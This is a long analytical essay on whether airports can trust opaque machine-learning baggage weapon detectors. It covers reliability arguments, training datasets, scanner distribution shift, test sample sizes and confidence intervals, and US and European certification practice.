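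Developers usually test a network on examples held back from training but taken from the same source. Duede points out that training can yield many networks that do equally well on such a test and then behave differently in use. The test can't separate the good networks from the bad ones, and because the networks are opaque, inspecting them doesn't help much. Unusual cases make the problem worse. In many fields each kind of oddity is rare, but there are so many kinds that unusual cases are common, and no test set can include every kind. Luggage is probably like this. Few passengers carry a trumpet or sewing machine parts, but screeners at a busy airport will see something equally unusual every day.

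People can rely on a thermometer in a room where nobody has tested it, even if they don't know the theory, because mercury expands the same way there. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his time couldn't explain how the lenses worked. He could rely on them without that explanation because a physical process connected the object to the image in the eyepiece. People trust computer simulations for a different reason, which is that the programmers know which equations they are solving and when their method is sound.

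A network has neither advantage, according to Duede. It runs on a physical computer, but its output depends on a mathematical function that training produced, and nobody knows what principles the function follows or where they stop holding. He also rejects a comparison with human experts. A physicist can accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because other mathematicians can check the proof, but nobody can check a network's reasons, if it has any.

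At a checkpoint, people have different grounds for trusting the scanner and the software that reads its images. Trust in the scanner rests on physics, because steel absorbs X-rays in an unfamiliar bag just as it did in the laboratory. If the software recognises a pistol lying flat and one standing upright, it will probably recognise one tilted halfway between, but no law of physics guarantees this.

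Duede's argument is strongest against a test that uses bags much like the training bags. A laboratory can run a better test by trying to make the detector fail, using unfamiliar weapons, awkward angles and a lot of clutter. Trust based on this test still relies on past cases, but they are more varied and more difficult. Duede accepts that opacity doesn't matter where someone can check the output independently. At a checkpoint, staff can search the bags the detector flags, so his worry is mainly about the bags it clears.

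### Which record applies to this bag

Every bag belongs to many classes, and the detector may have a different record on each. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 bags containing firearms through the detector, which alarms on 950 of them. Of the 1,000 bags, 900 hold mostly clothes, and the detector alarms on 870 of those. The other 100 are full of electronics, and it alarms on only 80.

Suppose a passenger hides a pistol in a bag full of electronics. The chance of an alarm is 95% if we class the bag only as one with a firearm, but 80% if we class it as one full of electronics. The bag may also be small, and the rate for small bags may be 98%. The premise that the bag is of the tested kind is true for each class, but the chance of an alarm differs between them. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

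Continuing to narrow the class doesn't help. The laboratory may have tested only five small bags full of electronics, and if the airport added enough detail, the class would contain only this bag and have no test record.

A reasonable reply is that some classes are better than others even if none is uniquely correct. The airport should use the narrowest class that is defined by features known to affect the detector and still contains enough test bags. Once staff know that electronics hide weapons, they can't quote 95% for this bag and say that nothing suggests it is an exception. Which class to use also depends on the decision being made. An airport choosing a detector needs the rate across the mix of bags in which people are likely to hide weapons. If smugglers learn to use electronics, this overall rate will fall towards 80%, even though the software hasn't changed.

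The reply only works for differences that someone thought to check. If the detector does badly on bags with a certain lining, and no tester recorded the linings, the airport will keep using the wrong rate without knowing it.

### From a rate to a decision

Suppose the airport has found the right class, and the detector catches 95% of the firearms in it. The record still doesn't show which bags hold the other 5%. Durán and Pozzi illustrate this difficulty with a cancer program that has a good record but tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy. Under computational reliabilism, the program still counts as reliable, since reliable processes sometimes fail. Durán and Pozzi ask whether doctors are entitled to keep relying on it or must reconsider the conditions in which they use it.

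A reliabilist can say that a track record, whether a program's or a human screener's, isn't meant to settle a single case. Durán adds that a program stops counting as reliable if its failures continue. That is less reassuring at an airport, where one miss could be catastrophic and nobody would want to wait for a pattern of failures. The airport has to consider how bad an error would be as well as how often errors happen.

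Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief isn't enough to justify an action. They describe a program that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and want to be safe. Similarly, two airports could trust an alarm equally but disagree about whether to open the bag or scan it again.

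### Knowing when to overrule

Buijsman objects that even a very accurate program may not improve the decisions people make with it. A person with the final say has to judge whether the program is right before following or overruling it, and she may have no way to do that without reasons for its output.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the output of a program that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their answers. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a control group without the program. When they disagreed with the program, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. People can also defer too much. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with a program that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, apparently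 because they made less effort.

These results show that an airport can't assume its checkpoint will be as accurate as its detector. They are weaker evidence that screeners need explanations, because a screener who doubts an alarm can open the bag, while someone reading a hotel review can't check whether it is honest. Buijsman also concedes that the usual explanation methods have brought little or no improvement in such experiments, though a few designed for a particular task have helped.

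His other argument is that developers who don't know why a program failed may struggle to stop it from failing again. The cause is sometimes easy to guess, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, but most errors are harder to explain. The argument applies to a baggage detector even in alarm-only viewing.

Buijsman and the reliabilists disagree less than his title suggests. He says his question is whether people may use opaque systems, and he does not claim that they need explanations to be justified in believing an output. He also allows that if an opaque system leads to better results despite the difficulties, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. He wants people to be able to explain the final decision without appealing to the program, as a screener who has found a knife can.

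### What an explanation would be for

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability, or being understandable to people, matters only as a means to other ends, which can often be reached in other ways. Buijsman describes three of the ends she considers. The first is justifying belief in an output, and she gives the reliabilist answer that a reliable process is enough. The second is preventing discrimination, which people can detect by comparing outcomes across groups. The third is deciding what to do when a person and a program disagree, where she suggests it is enough to know which features the program took into account.

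Buijsman doubts the last suggestion because, in experiments, showing people how much weight a program gave to each feature did little or nothing to improve their decisions. At a checkpoint, a search usually settles the disagreement after an alarm. If the detector clears a bag in alarm-only viewing, no screener has an opinion that could conflict with the result, and the airport lets the bag through because of the detector's record.

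## Matching the training data to the job

The detector's record is evidence of its reliability only for bags like those in the record, and passengers may pack bags that differ from them. An airport can test the detector on more kinds of bags, and it can also limit the conditions in which it uses the detector. Robbins (2019) defends the second approach in *AI and the path to envelopment*, arguing that people may use a machine whose reasoning they can't follow if they confine it to a setting where it does its job without harming anyone.

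### Building an envelope

In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the word more broadly to mean the surroundings people build so that a simple machine can succeed. A humanoid robot at a kitchen sink might scrub a nonstick pan with a rough brush, or mistake a tablet computer for a plate. A dishwasher avoids most of these problems because it is a closed box and a person loads it.

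Floridi was explaining why some machines work. Robbins turns the envelope into a condition for using a machine at all. If nobody can build one, or it would cost too much, he thinks it is unethical to use the machine, and he puts driverless cars on ordinary roads in this group. To build an envelope, people need to know the machine's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries (the situations it is expected to meet). For a baggage weapon detector, the five might look like this:

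| | At the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| **Training data** | Labelled CT images of cabin bags, with a count for each type of item and each scanner model |
| **Inputs** | The 3-D image of one bag, and nothing about the passenger |
| **Function** | To find guns, knives and other listed items, but not explosives |
| **Outputs** | An alarm with a mark on the image, or a clear |
| **Boundaries** | Cabin bags in the listed trays, on the scanner model and software version that the laboratory tested |

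The airport can enforce most of this, but the boundaries are the weak point because a passenger can put almost anything into a bag that fits through the scanner. Robbins holds that if people can't foresee a machine's inputs, its outputs must be such that this doesn't matter. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, meets this condition because it can only produce legal moves. A driverless car fails it because the car encounters endless new situations and its outputs can kill.

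A weapon detector that only gives screeners a cue is closer to AlphaGo, while one used for alarm-only viewing, where screeners see only the bags it flags, is more like the car. The airport could narrow the conditions in which it relies on the detector by sending some bags to a screener whatever the detector's output, such as those with a block too dense for the X-rays to penetrate.

Robbins also concludes that when a machine is made of several algorithms, people need this knowledge about each part as well as the whole. This matters at a checkpoint because the scanner's software builds the image before the detector receives it. An update to the scanner can therefore change the detector's inputs even if nobody has changed the detector.

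### How far a score extends

As Robbins concedes, an enveloped machine may still perform poorly, so the airport also needs an accuracy figure. Knowing what data the machine was trained on helps the airport judge how far that figure applies.

Suppose two suppliers quote a detection rate of 95% from the same laboratory test, which used metal pistols and one scanner model. One supplier trained its detector only on images from that scanner model, and the other used images from five. An airport installing a different scanner model has more reason to expect the second detector to maintain its detection rate, but would still need to test it. If neither the training images nor the test included plastic pistols, the 95% rate gives the airport no good reason to expect either detector to find one.

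Robbins gives the example of skin-cancer programs that developers trained mostly on images of fair-skinned patients. The programs do poorly on darker skin. A hospital that knows about the training images can test such a program on darker-skinned patients first, or use it only for patients like those in the images.

Training data can also give people a reason to doubt a score. In *CRaFT-XDet*, Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) report that they trained a detector only on SIXray, a public collection of X-ray images, and that it scored 0.817 out of 1 on another collection, HiXray. According to Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025) in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, SIXray has labels for guns, knives and hand tools, while HiXray has labels for chargers, water, laptops, phones, tablets, cosmetics and lighters. I find it hard to see how a network could learn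 to identify laptops from images in which nobody had labelled one, so I wouldn't rely on this score without an explanation of what it measured.

But a list of training images doesn't show which features the network learned from them. Sigman, Spell and colleagues (2020), in *Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats*, trained a network on two sets of images. Contractors for TSA had staged the bags in the first set, with a threat in every image. The second set came from passengers' bags at real checkpoints, which the researchers assumed were harmless. The trained network gave no false alarms on a separate set of real checkpoint bags.

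This was a bad sign, because the network could have learned to tell which set an image came from and clear everything from a real checkpoint. Such a detector might miss a gun in a real passenger's bag. Sigman and colleagues suspected that the network was using a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer only in the training data. They knew where all their images came from but could only guess at the feature, which might have been noise at the edge of the image, traces of the prototype scanners, or the way bags crowd together on a busy belt.

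### What to ask the supplier

Makers mostly keep their training images private, but researchers have published several collections that show what an airport should ask about. The figures below come from Cani and colleagues; *Towards Real-World Prohibited Item Detection* (2021), which introduced the PIDray collection; and *OneFocus*, by Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026), who built MMXray.

| Collection | Images | Source of the bags | Labelled items |
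|---|---|---|---|
| SIXray (2019) | 1,059,231, of which 8,929 have a labelled item | Subway stations | Guns, knives, hand tools |
| PIDray (2021) | 47,677 | Volunteers' bags, with items added by researchers | 12 types, including guns, knives and bullets |
| HiXray (2021) | 45,364 | An international airport | 8 everyday types, no guns or knives |
| CLCXray (2022) | 9,565 | 4,543 from subways, 5,022 staged | Blades and liquid containers |
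| MMXray (2026) | 52,124 | Airports, subways and parcel centres, plus 3,000 synthetic images | 28 types |

The first thing to ask for is the number of images of each type of item. HiXray comes from a working airport and was labelled by security staff, but it would be useless for training a gun detector. A long list of types can also mislead. DET-COMPASS, another public collection, covers 370 types with 1,928 images, according to Wen and colleagues, or about five per type. The types must also match what the airport wants to stop. MMXray includes mobile phones and laptops as contraband, so a detector that flagged everything on that list would stop nearly every passenger.

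The airport should then ask who packed the bags, because data described as "real" may still be partly staged. The PIDray team set up scanners at airports, subway stations and railway stations, and randomly put prohibited items into volunteers' bags. The bags and places were real, but no smuggler had hidden the items. Staging may be the best available method because real cases are so rare. Sigman and colleagues note that TSA caught 4,432 firearms in carry-on bags in 2019, among about a billion passengers.

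It helps to ask for counts of real and staged images rather than proportions. Cani and colleagues report nine staged images for every real one in CLCXray's test set, and eight real images for every staged one in the rest of the collection. The second ratio can't be right, because it would require more than 7,600 real images and the whole collection has only 4,543.

Labels need checking as well. Another team later searched the SIXray images labelled as free of prohibited items and found 2,578 that contained them. More than a fifth of the SIXray images now known to show a prohibited item had been counted as harmless. A network trained on such errors learns to clear weapons, and a test that includes them counts correct alarms as false. An airport should ask who labelled the images, whether a second person checked them, and whether software did part of the work. For MMXray, an AI model wrote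 many of the image descriptions, and people checked them.

### Synthetic images and duplicates

A supplier that has few images of a weapon can make more by computer. Wen and colleagues cut a weapon out of one X-ray image and place it in an image of a harmless bag. They can't simply average the two pictures, because of how X-rays pass through matter. A material with optical depth φ reduces the intensity of the rays from I₀ to I₀e^(−φ). When two materials overlap, their optical depths add up:

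intensity = I₀e^(−(φ₁ + φ₂))

If a knife lets through 20% of the rays and the clothes around it let through 50%, the two together let through 10%. Averaging the two pictures would give 35%, which is far too bright. Wen and colleagues therefore add the optical depths. They place the item at a random position where all of it fits inside the bag.

This makes the overlap look right, but a person hiding a knife doesn't choose a random position. An airport should ask what share of the training images is synthetic, and whether the supplier has compared detectors trained with and without synthetic images. It should also ask for a separate score on real scans, because a high score on synthetic ones may only mean that the detector is good at finding pasted-in weapons.

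The US Department of Homeland Security released a collection of synthetic scans in 2026. According to FedScoop, the company Cignal made them to resemble scans from TSA's equipment, and scanner manufacturers and other developers can request access. A department spokesperson said that synthetic images can be produced quickly and at scale. The collection has only 250 images, while PIDray has 29,457 for training alone. It may be useful for trying out software, but it is probably too small to train a detector by itself.

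The last thing to ask about is duplicates, because the network may get a test image right only by having memorised it from the training set. Removing identical files isn't enough. A scanner may take two views of one bag, and if the supplier sorts images at random, one view can end up in each set. Researchers who stage bags may also reuse the same few pistols, so that a test measures whether the network recognises those particular pistols. The supplier should keep all images of a given bag, and ideally of a given weapon, in the same set.

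Pooling public collections is also risky because some of them overlap. DET-COMPASS, for example, derives from an older collection called COMPASS-XP. A supplier that trained a classifier on one and tested it on the other could be testing it on images already used for training.

### Moving to another scanner

Even a detector with well-chosen training images may do worse on a different scanner. Many scanners measure X-rays at two energies, and their software uses the measurements to colour the image by type of material. The PIDray team used machines from three manufacturers and found that objects and backgrounds differed somewhat in size and colour. A network may have learned to associate steel with one machine's exact shade of blue. Screeners may not notice the problem, because people can't see some of the differences that affect a network. A difference between the training images and the images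 a detector sees in use is called distribution shift.

In 2022, researchers published the Endogenous Domain Shift (EDS) collection to study how differences between scanners affect detection. They packed bags with ten types of everyday objects, including knives, scissors and bottles, and scanned them on three machines that differed in specification and wear, producing 14,219 images. Researchers train a detector on images from one machine and test it on images from another, which gives six pairings.

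Studies usually report a detector's results as mean average precision. For each type of object, this measure combines the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct, then averages the results across all types. In the version used here, a report counts as correct only if the detector's box overlaps the true one by at least half. The score isn't a detection rate, and it can fall when the detector alarms on the right bags but draws its boxes badly.

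Cani and colleagues tested ten detectors on the six pairings. YOLOv8, a widely used detector, scored 0.547 on average, ranging from 0.454 to 0.619 depending on which two scanners were involved. It scored between 0.733 and 0.901 on five other collections, where training and test images came from the same collection. Some or all of this gap may arise because the EDS images are harder. Cani and colleagues give no score for a detector trained and tested on the same EDS machine, so the size of the drop caused by changing scanners is unknown.

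The results show that an ordinary test is a poor guide to which detector will work best on an unfamiliar scanner. YOLOv8 beat Co-DETR, a slower detector, by 0.897 to 0.852 on PIDray, but lost to it by 0.653 to 0.547 across the EDS scanners. An airport that chose between them by their PIDray scores would have picked YOLOv8, which did worse on an unfamiliar machine.

These experiments used flat X-ray images. Switching from one CT scanner to another might reduce the classifier's performance by more or less than the experiments found, and the airport would have to measure the effect.

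### How much adaptation recovers

The most reliable remedy is to collect and label images from the new scanner and retrain the detector on them, but this is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to adapt a detector using unlabelled images, which an airport can collect just by running the new scanner.

*ALDI-ray* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025) tests one such method on the EDS collection. The method first trains a detector on labelled images from the old scanner, then copies it. The copy, called the teacher, processes a lightly altered image from the new scanner, while the original, called the student, processes a heavily altered version of the same image. Training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's, and the teacher's weights gradually move towards the student's. The student thus adapts to the new images without anyone labelling them. However, if the teacher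 misses a certain kind of knife on the new scanner, the student may learn to miss it too.

The average score over the six pairings rose from 40.2 to 56.4 out of 100 after adaptation. The true gain may be smaller, because the paper's scores for each type of object average 49.6 before adaptation and 62.0 after it, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. The score for knives rose from 16.5 to 41.4 but was still the lowest of the ten types, and the score for umbrellas fell.

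Using a more modern network made about as much difference. The best of the three networks that Heidari and colleagues tried averaged 72.5 with the same adaptation method. They don't report its score without adaptation, so some of its advantage may have nothing to do with the change of scanner. They also don't report the score of a detector trained with labelled images from the new scanner, which is needed to work out what share of the loss the method recovers.

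Another option is to vary the original training images. *On the impact of using X-ray energy response imagery for object detection* (2021) describes four networks trained on images from one scanner and tested on finding laptops in images from other scanners. All four did better when they were trained on the underlying energy measurements as well as the coloured pictures, even though the test used only coloured pictures.

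Sigman and colleagues adapted their detector to real checkpoint bags by training it against two additional networks, which used its internal values to classify images as staged or real. The training penalised the detector when those networks classified images correctly, which discouraged it from relying on differences between staged and real images. Detection improved on staged bags, but the researchers withheld the results for real checkpoint bags on national security grounds.

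Adaptation can spare an airport from labelling thousands of training images, but the airport still needs labelled test images from the new scanner to check whether the method worked. The adapted network is also a new version of the software, so the old version's test results do not apply to it.

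## Testing the detector before relying on it

A retrained network needs its own test, and so does a detector that an airport is about to buy. The conclusions the airport can draw from the number of alarms depend on how many bags the testers packed and how they chose them.

### Why 59 bags

Suppose the airport requires a detection rate of at least 95% for pistols. Testers put a pistol in each of n bags, and the detector alarms on every one. A detector that catches only 95% of pistols in the long run could do this by luck. It has a 0.95 chance of catching each pistol, so its chance of catching all n is 0.95ⁿ. With 20 bags that chance is 36%, so a perfect score on 20 bags is weak evidence that the detector meets the requirement.

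By convention, testers usually accept a 5% risk of being fooled in this way. They therefore need enough bags that

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

which means 59 bags. A detector with a rate below 95% would be even less likely to catch all 59, so a perfect score supports a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. For a rate of 99%, the same calculation gives 299 bags.

The 95% confidence figure means that the test would pass an inadequate detector at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that this detector has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the detector was to be good enough before it was tested.

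If testers allow one miss, they need more bags, because a mediocre detector can pass in more ways. A detector with a 5% miss rate passes a test of n bags with probability 0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance of no misses plus the chance of exactly one. This falls below 5% at 93 bags.

| Misses allowed | Bags needed | Chance that a 95% detector passes | Chance that a 99% detector passes |
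|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 5.0% | 87% |

The last column gives a reason to run the bigger test. A detector that catches 99% of pistols would fail the 59-bag test almost half the time, so the airport might reject it over a single unlucky miss.

Testers also have to choose a row before they start. If they run 59 bags, see one miss and then add 34 more bags to reach 93, the detector gets two chances to pass. A 95% detector would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

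### The range around a measured rate

If a detector catches 95 pistols out of 100, the exact binomial interval gives the range of true detection rates that could plausibly have produced that score. Its lower end is the rate at which a score of 95 or better would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a score of 95 or worse would be equally rare. For 95 out of 100, the interval runs from 88.7% to 98.4%, so a supplier with this result can't claim to have demonstrated a 95% detection rate, or even 90%. For 950 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 93.5% and 96.3%.

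This interval allows for error in both directions, while the 59-bag calculation covers only the possibility that the rate might be too low. The interval after 59 catches out of 59 therefore starts at 93.9%, and raising that to 95% would take 72 catches out of 72. Either method is acceptable, but the airport and the supplier should agree on one in advance.

If the detector has no misses in n bags, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. The rule comes from the same equation as before. If the miss rate is p, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and this equals 0.05 when np is almost exactly 3. With the same confidence, no misses in 60 bags means a miss rate below about 5%, and no misses in 3,000 means one below about 0.1%.

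Harmless bags are much easier to find. If the detector alarms on 300 out of 10,000, the measured false-alarm rate is 3%, with an interval from 2.7% to 3.4%. At the invented airport, which handles 20,000 bags a day, that is about 535 to 670 false alarms daily, an estimate precise enough to decide how many search tables to set up. But 10,000 bags is only half a day's traffic there, and people may pack differently on a Monday morning in February than at the start of the school holidays. The interval allows for chance in which bags turned up, but not for such differences in packing.

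### Ten kinds of weapon

A test with 59 bags could include ten types of item, with about six bags of each. Catching all six knives supports a detection rate for knives of only about 61%, and a good average across all types could hide a low rate for one of them. An airport that wants to be confident of a 95% detection rate for each type therefore needs 59 bags per type, or 590 in total.

A test like this is hard to pass. A detector that catches 99% of every type would catch all 590 bags only about 0.3% of the time. If testers packed 1,240 bags and allowed two misses per type, the same detector would pass on all ten types only about a quarter of the time. A fair test of ten types may therefore need several thousand bags, unless the airport accepts less certainty about some of them.

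### When a bag counts for less than one

All these figures assume that each bag is a separate trial. If testers scan one pistol 59 times in the same bag, they mostly learn that the detector can find that pistol in that bag. With several pistols, a formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of what the scans are worth:

effective number of bags = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of scans per pistol, and r is the correlation between results for the same pistol. If r is 0, the result of one scan doesn't help predict the next for the same pistol. If r is 1, the detector always gives the same output for the same pistol. Suppose testers scan six pistols ten times each and r is 0.3. The 60 scans then give about as much information as 16 independent scans. If r is 1, they give only as much as six.

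Testers can also make the job too easy. A pistol lying flat on a folded shirt is easier to find than one standing on end behind a laptop charger, so testing on easy bags, however many, doesn't show how well the detector does on hard ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software test cases have to be statistically representative of the inputs in use, since an operating system, for example, can be much less reliable at one site than at another.

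The National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) proposes standard sets of bags for measuring detection and false-alarm rates. It also illustrates a test article that surrounds several simulated explosives with ordinary luggage materials such as food, clothes, plastic and aluminium. A standard set is useful for comparing detectors only if it stays out of their training data.

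Repeated testing weakens the evidence too. If a supplier keeps retraining its detector but the detection rate stays at 95%, each version has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-bag test. After 14 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is about 50%, and the supplier will advertise that one. This would happen even with fresh bags each time. If the testers reuse the same bags and tell the supplier which ones the detector missed, the supplier can also train the next version to catch those bags.

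A new version may also be worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a program. In their view, confidence in the repair can come only from running the program for a long time without a failure. Retraining can alter most of a network's values at once, so their warning applies at least as strongly to a retrained baggage detector.

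The supplier shouldn't choose the test cases either. Even an honest supplier can get a flattering result, because its engineers will tend to think of hiding places they have already trained the detector to handle. According to AFCEA, a defence-electronics association, the director of the US government's Transportation Security Laboratory (TSL) said that companies may claim to detect certain explosives and the laboratory may then find that they can't.

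### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems must fail so rarely that no feasible test would be long enough to confirm their reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Treating the software as a black box, they calculated that testers running a single copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for one failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

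Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Someone with no prior opinion about a program who sees it run for a thousand hours without a failure can give it only an even chance of running for another thousand without one. To give it the same chance of running for a billion more hours, they would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure.

One reason a baggage detector escapes this difficulty is that its target is modest. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant had to fail no more than once in ten million times that it was needed. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 30 million trials without a failure, compared with 60 for a miss rate of 5%.

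The other reason is that testers can stage the threat. The invented airport sees one firearm every five days, so testers there would wait 295 days for 59 of them, and they wouldn't find out about most of the ones the detector missed. In a laboratory, they can scan 59 bags with pistols in a day or so. Butler and Finelli allow for this case, calculating that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, even their one-in-a-billion requirement would need only 16 days of testing. They add that someone also has to check each answer, which often takes longer than running the program. Checkpoint testers can do this easily because they know what they packed.

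The rarity of real threats therefore doesn't make the detection rate hard to measure. But testers can't measure how often the detector would miss a weapon or a hiding place that none of them thought of. A very high target detection rate would also be hard to verify, since demonstrating 99.99% takes nearly 30,000 bags without a miss.

A supplier might offer to reach such numbers by simulation, pasting weapons into millions of stored images. Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computing has made very large tests feasible, but that doubts about the software running the test, and about whatever decides which outputs count as correct, then matter more. With a million pasted images, luck would hardly affect the result, but a flaw in the pasting method could affect every image.

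### How the United States tests

Most airports rely on official tests instead of running all of these themselves. GAO describes three stages of testing in the United States. The TSL, part of the research branch of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), checks whether a product meets TSA's detection requirements. TSA's own test facility then examines qualities such as reliability and ease of maintenance. Finally, TSA tries the equipment at selected airports. For the explosives standards that GAO reviewed, equipment reached airports two to seven years after the standard was approved.

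The laboratory runs certification tests without the maker present. Baum (2012) reports that a product first goes through readiness testing, after which the maker can act on the laboratory's feedback. For certification, the maker delivers the system, sets it up, trains the operators and leaves. Hallowell (2008), then the laboratory's director, told Congress that the laboratory divided its test and evaluation work into two independent functions. In slides about the laboratory, Krenzien calls certification testing an inherently governmental role. TSA has also let makers use outside testers since 2013, but GAO's *TSA Acquisitions* found that companies had used the option only five times.

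These arrangements make the laboratory independent of the seller but not of the government, since the laboratory and TSA are both part of DHS. The public accounts also deal mainly with explosives, so it is harder to know how the laboratory tests software that looks for guns and knives. TSA's detection standards are classified, and the public learns little more than that a product has passed. When SeeTrue announced its TSA certification in July 2026, it described the requirements as rigorous but gave neither rate.

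An official test can be weak without outsiders noticing. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* examined a field trial, run from January 2020 to April 2021, of a CT system that searches cargo for explosives. TSA couldn't use live explosives in the field, so it didn't measure the detection rate there. It relied on the manufacturer's own test kit, which ran two of the eight image-quality tests in the national standard and showed a green, yellow or red light. TSA officials said that the Transportation Security Laboratory (TSL) certified the kit's performance, but TSL officials said that it didn't.

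False-alarm rates in the trial were between half and twice the required rate. TSA did not consider this variation significant, but it had set no threshold for judging it. TSA also reported that the system met its maintenance and reliability targets without calculating how confident it could be in that result.

TSA's guidebook calls for that calculation and distinguishes requirements that a test has demonstrated with statistical confidence from those it has demonstrated without it. If the requirement is a 95% detection rate, a detector that catches 29 of 30 pistols has exceeded it in the test, with a score of 97%. But a detector with a true rate of exactly 95% would do at least this well 55% of the time, so the requirement has been demonstrated without statistical confidence. A public announcement that a detector "met the requirement" could refer to either kind of result.

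A detector is easier to test in the field with guns and knives than with explosives, because staff can safely put a disabled pistol through a checkpoint. An airport therefore has less reason to accept a coloured light as a substitute for testing with these weapons.

### How Europe tests

The Common Evaluation Process described earlier is more open about its procedure, but not about its results. ECAC's published answers (2025) list seven test centres, including the TSL. A Swiss centre has since been designated, and ECAC's *CEP test centres review testing activities and strengthen coordination for 2026 activities* (2026) reports that more than 100 tests were allocated in 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

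The maker pays for the test, but ECAC's management group chooses the test centre, partly by rotation, which may reduce a laboratory's temptation to be lenient. The maker's staff train the testers beforehand but aren't allowed to be present during the test. A full test starts with a small trial to see whether the product is worth testing further. The centre then runs the main statistical test and some exploratory work that doesn't count towards the result. Authorities from several countries review the draft report, and at least six must endorse it, including three whose own test centres take part.

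A full test is compulsory only for hardware that no centre has tested before. If a maker changes only the detection software, the centre can run the new version on raw scans saved from an earlier full test. This avoids another full test and allows a fair comparison with the old version, but it also reuses a test set after retraining. The risk from this reuse depends on what the maker learns between attempts. For most equipment, the test centre tells the maker some detection rates in conversation, using codes for the threats, and advises where possible on results that may help with further development. ECAC's list of what makers learn covers seven types of equipment, but not APIDS.

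ECAC warns that missing data or errors in the simulator can affect a re-test. Its published answers set no limit on how many versions a centre may run on the same scans, but the confidential test method may set one.

The public list of detectors that passed doesn't show which kind of test each version had. In July 2026, the Smiths Detection entry listed two versions of the algorithm and three dates. ECAC marked the May change as not affecting detection, but didn't mark the July change that way. A reader can't tell whether the second version was tested on new bags, tested on old scans, or not tested for detection at all.

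When a product passes, the full reports go to the national authorities of ECAC's 44 member states and to the European Commission, but not to airports. The maker receives a letter confirming only that the product met the standard. When a product fails, only the maker gets a letter, so outsiders can't find out how many products fail or how many attempts a listed detector needed. A listing is based only on laboratory tests and doesn't expire unless the standard becomes obsolete, so others have to test the detector during operation.

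### A pass without figures

An airport that receives a pass and no figures is relying on the tester's word. It knows that the detector met some minimum but not by how much, which matters for planning. If the secret minimum were 90%, a detector that catches 90% of firearms and one that catches 95% would both pass. At the invented airport, which sees about 73 firearms a year, the first would miss about seven and the second three or four.

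A laboratory could publish the design of its test and keep the results secret. A smuggler would gain little from learning that the testers used 300 bags, 80 different pistols and scans that the maker had never seen. But airports would know from the design how far to trust a pass, even without knowing the score.

It also matters whether the tester has been right before. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a method: after n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). They apply it to ways of developing software, but it also works for ways of testing. By July 2026 ECAC had listed two prohibited-item detectors. Even if both deserve their listing, the formula gives only a three in four chance that the next one will. The test centres' longer experience with other equipment should raise that figure, provided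 that somebody has compared their results with what later happened in airports. Such comparisons are needed because even careful work can be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents are often wrong for reasons other than dishonesty.

In Europe, the national authority is the airport's best source because it has the full report. It may be unable to disclose the rates, but it could tell the airport whether the centre tested each type of item separately, whether the installed version had a full test or a re-test, and whether the result is good enough for alarm-only viewing or only for giving screeners a cue. If the authority has checked the report for these points and takes responsibility for its conclusion, the airport can reasonably rely on a pass without seeing the figures.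 A press release announcing certification is a much weaker basis, even when it is accurate.

The airport can also run a small test of its own with the authority's help. It could pack 59 bags the way its passengers do, each with a different disabled pistol. This wouldn't replace the official test, and it would cover only pistols. But a detector that catches 95% of pistols packed this way would miss seven or more of the 59 only about 3% of the time. If the detector missed that many, the airport would have good reason to delay using it until someone had found the cause.

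## Failures that a high average score can hide

Suppose a laboratory tests a detector on 1,000 bags, each containing one weapon, with 100 bags for each of ten types of weapon. The detector catches every weapon of nine types but only half of the weapons of the tenth type. It catches 950 out of 1,000, so the laboratory reports a detection rate of 95%. But someone who knows which type the detector often misses, and packs a weapon of that type, has an even chance of getting it through.

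### When people choose what to pack

The overall detection rate is a weighted average of the rates for each type:

detection rate = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + q₁₀d₁₀

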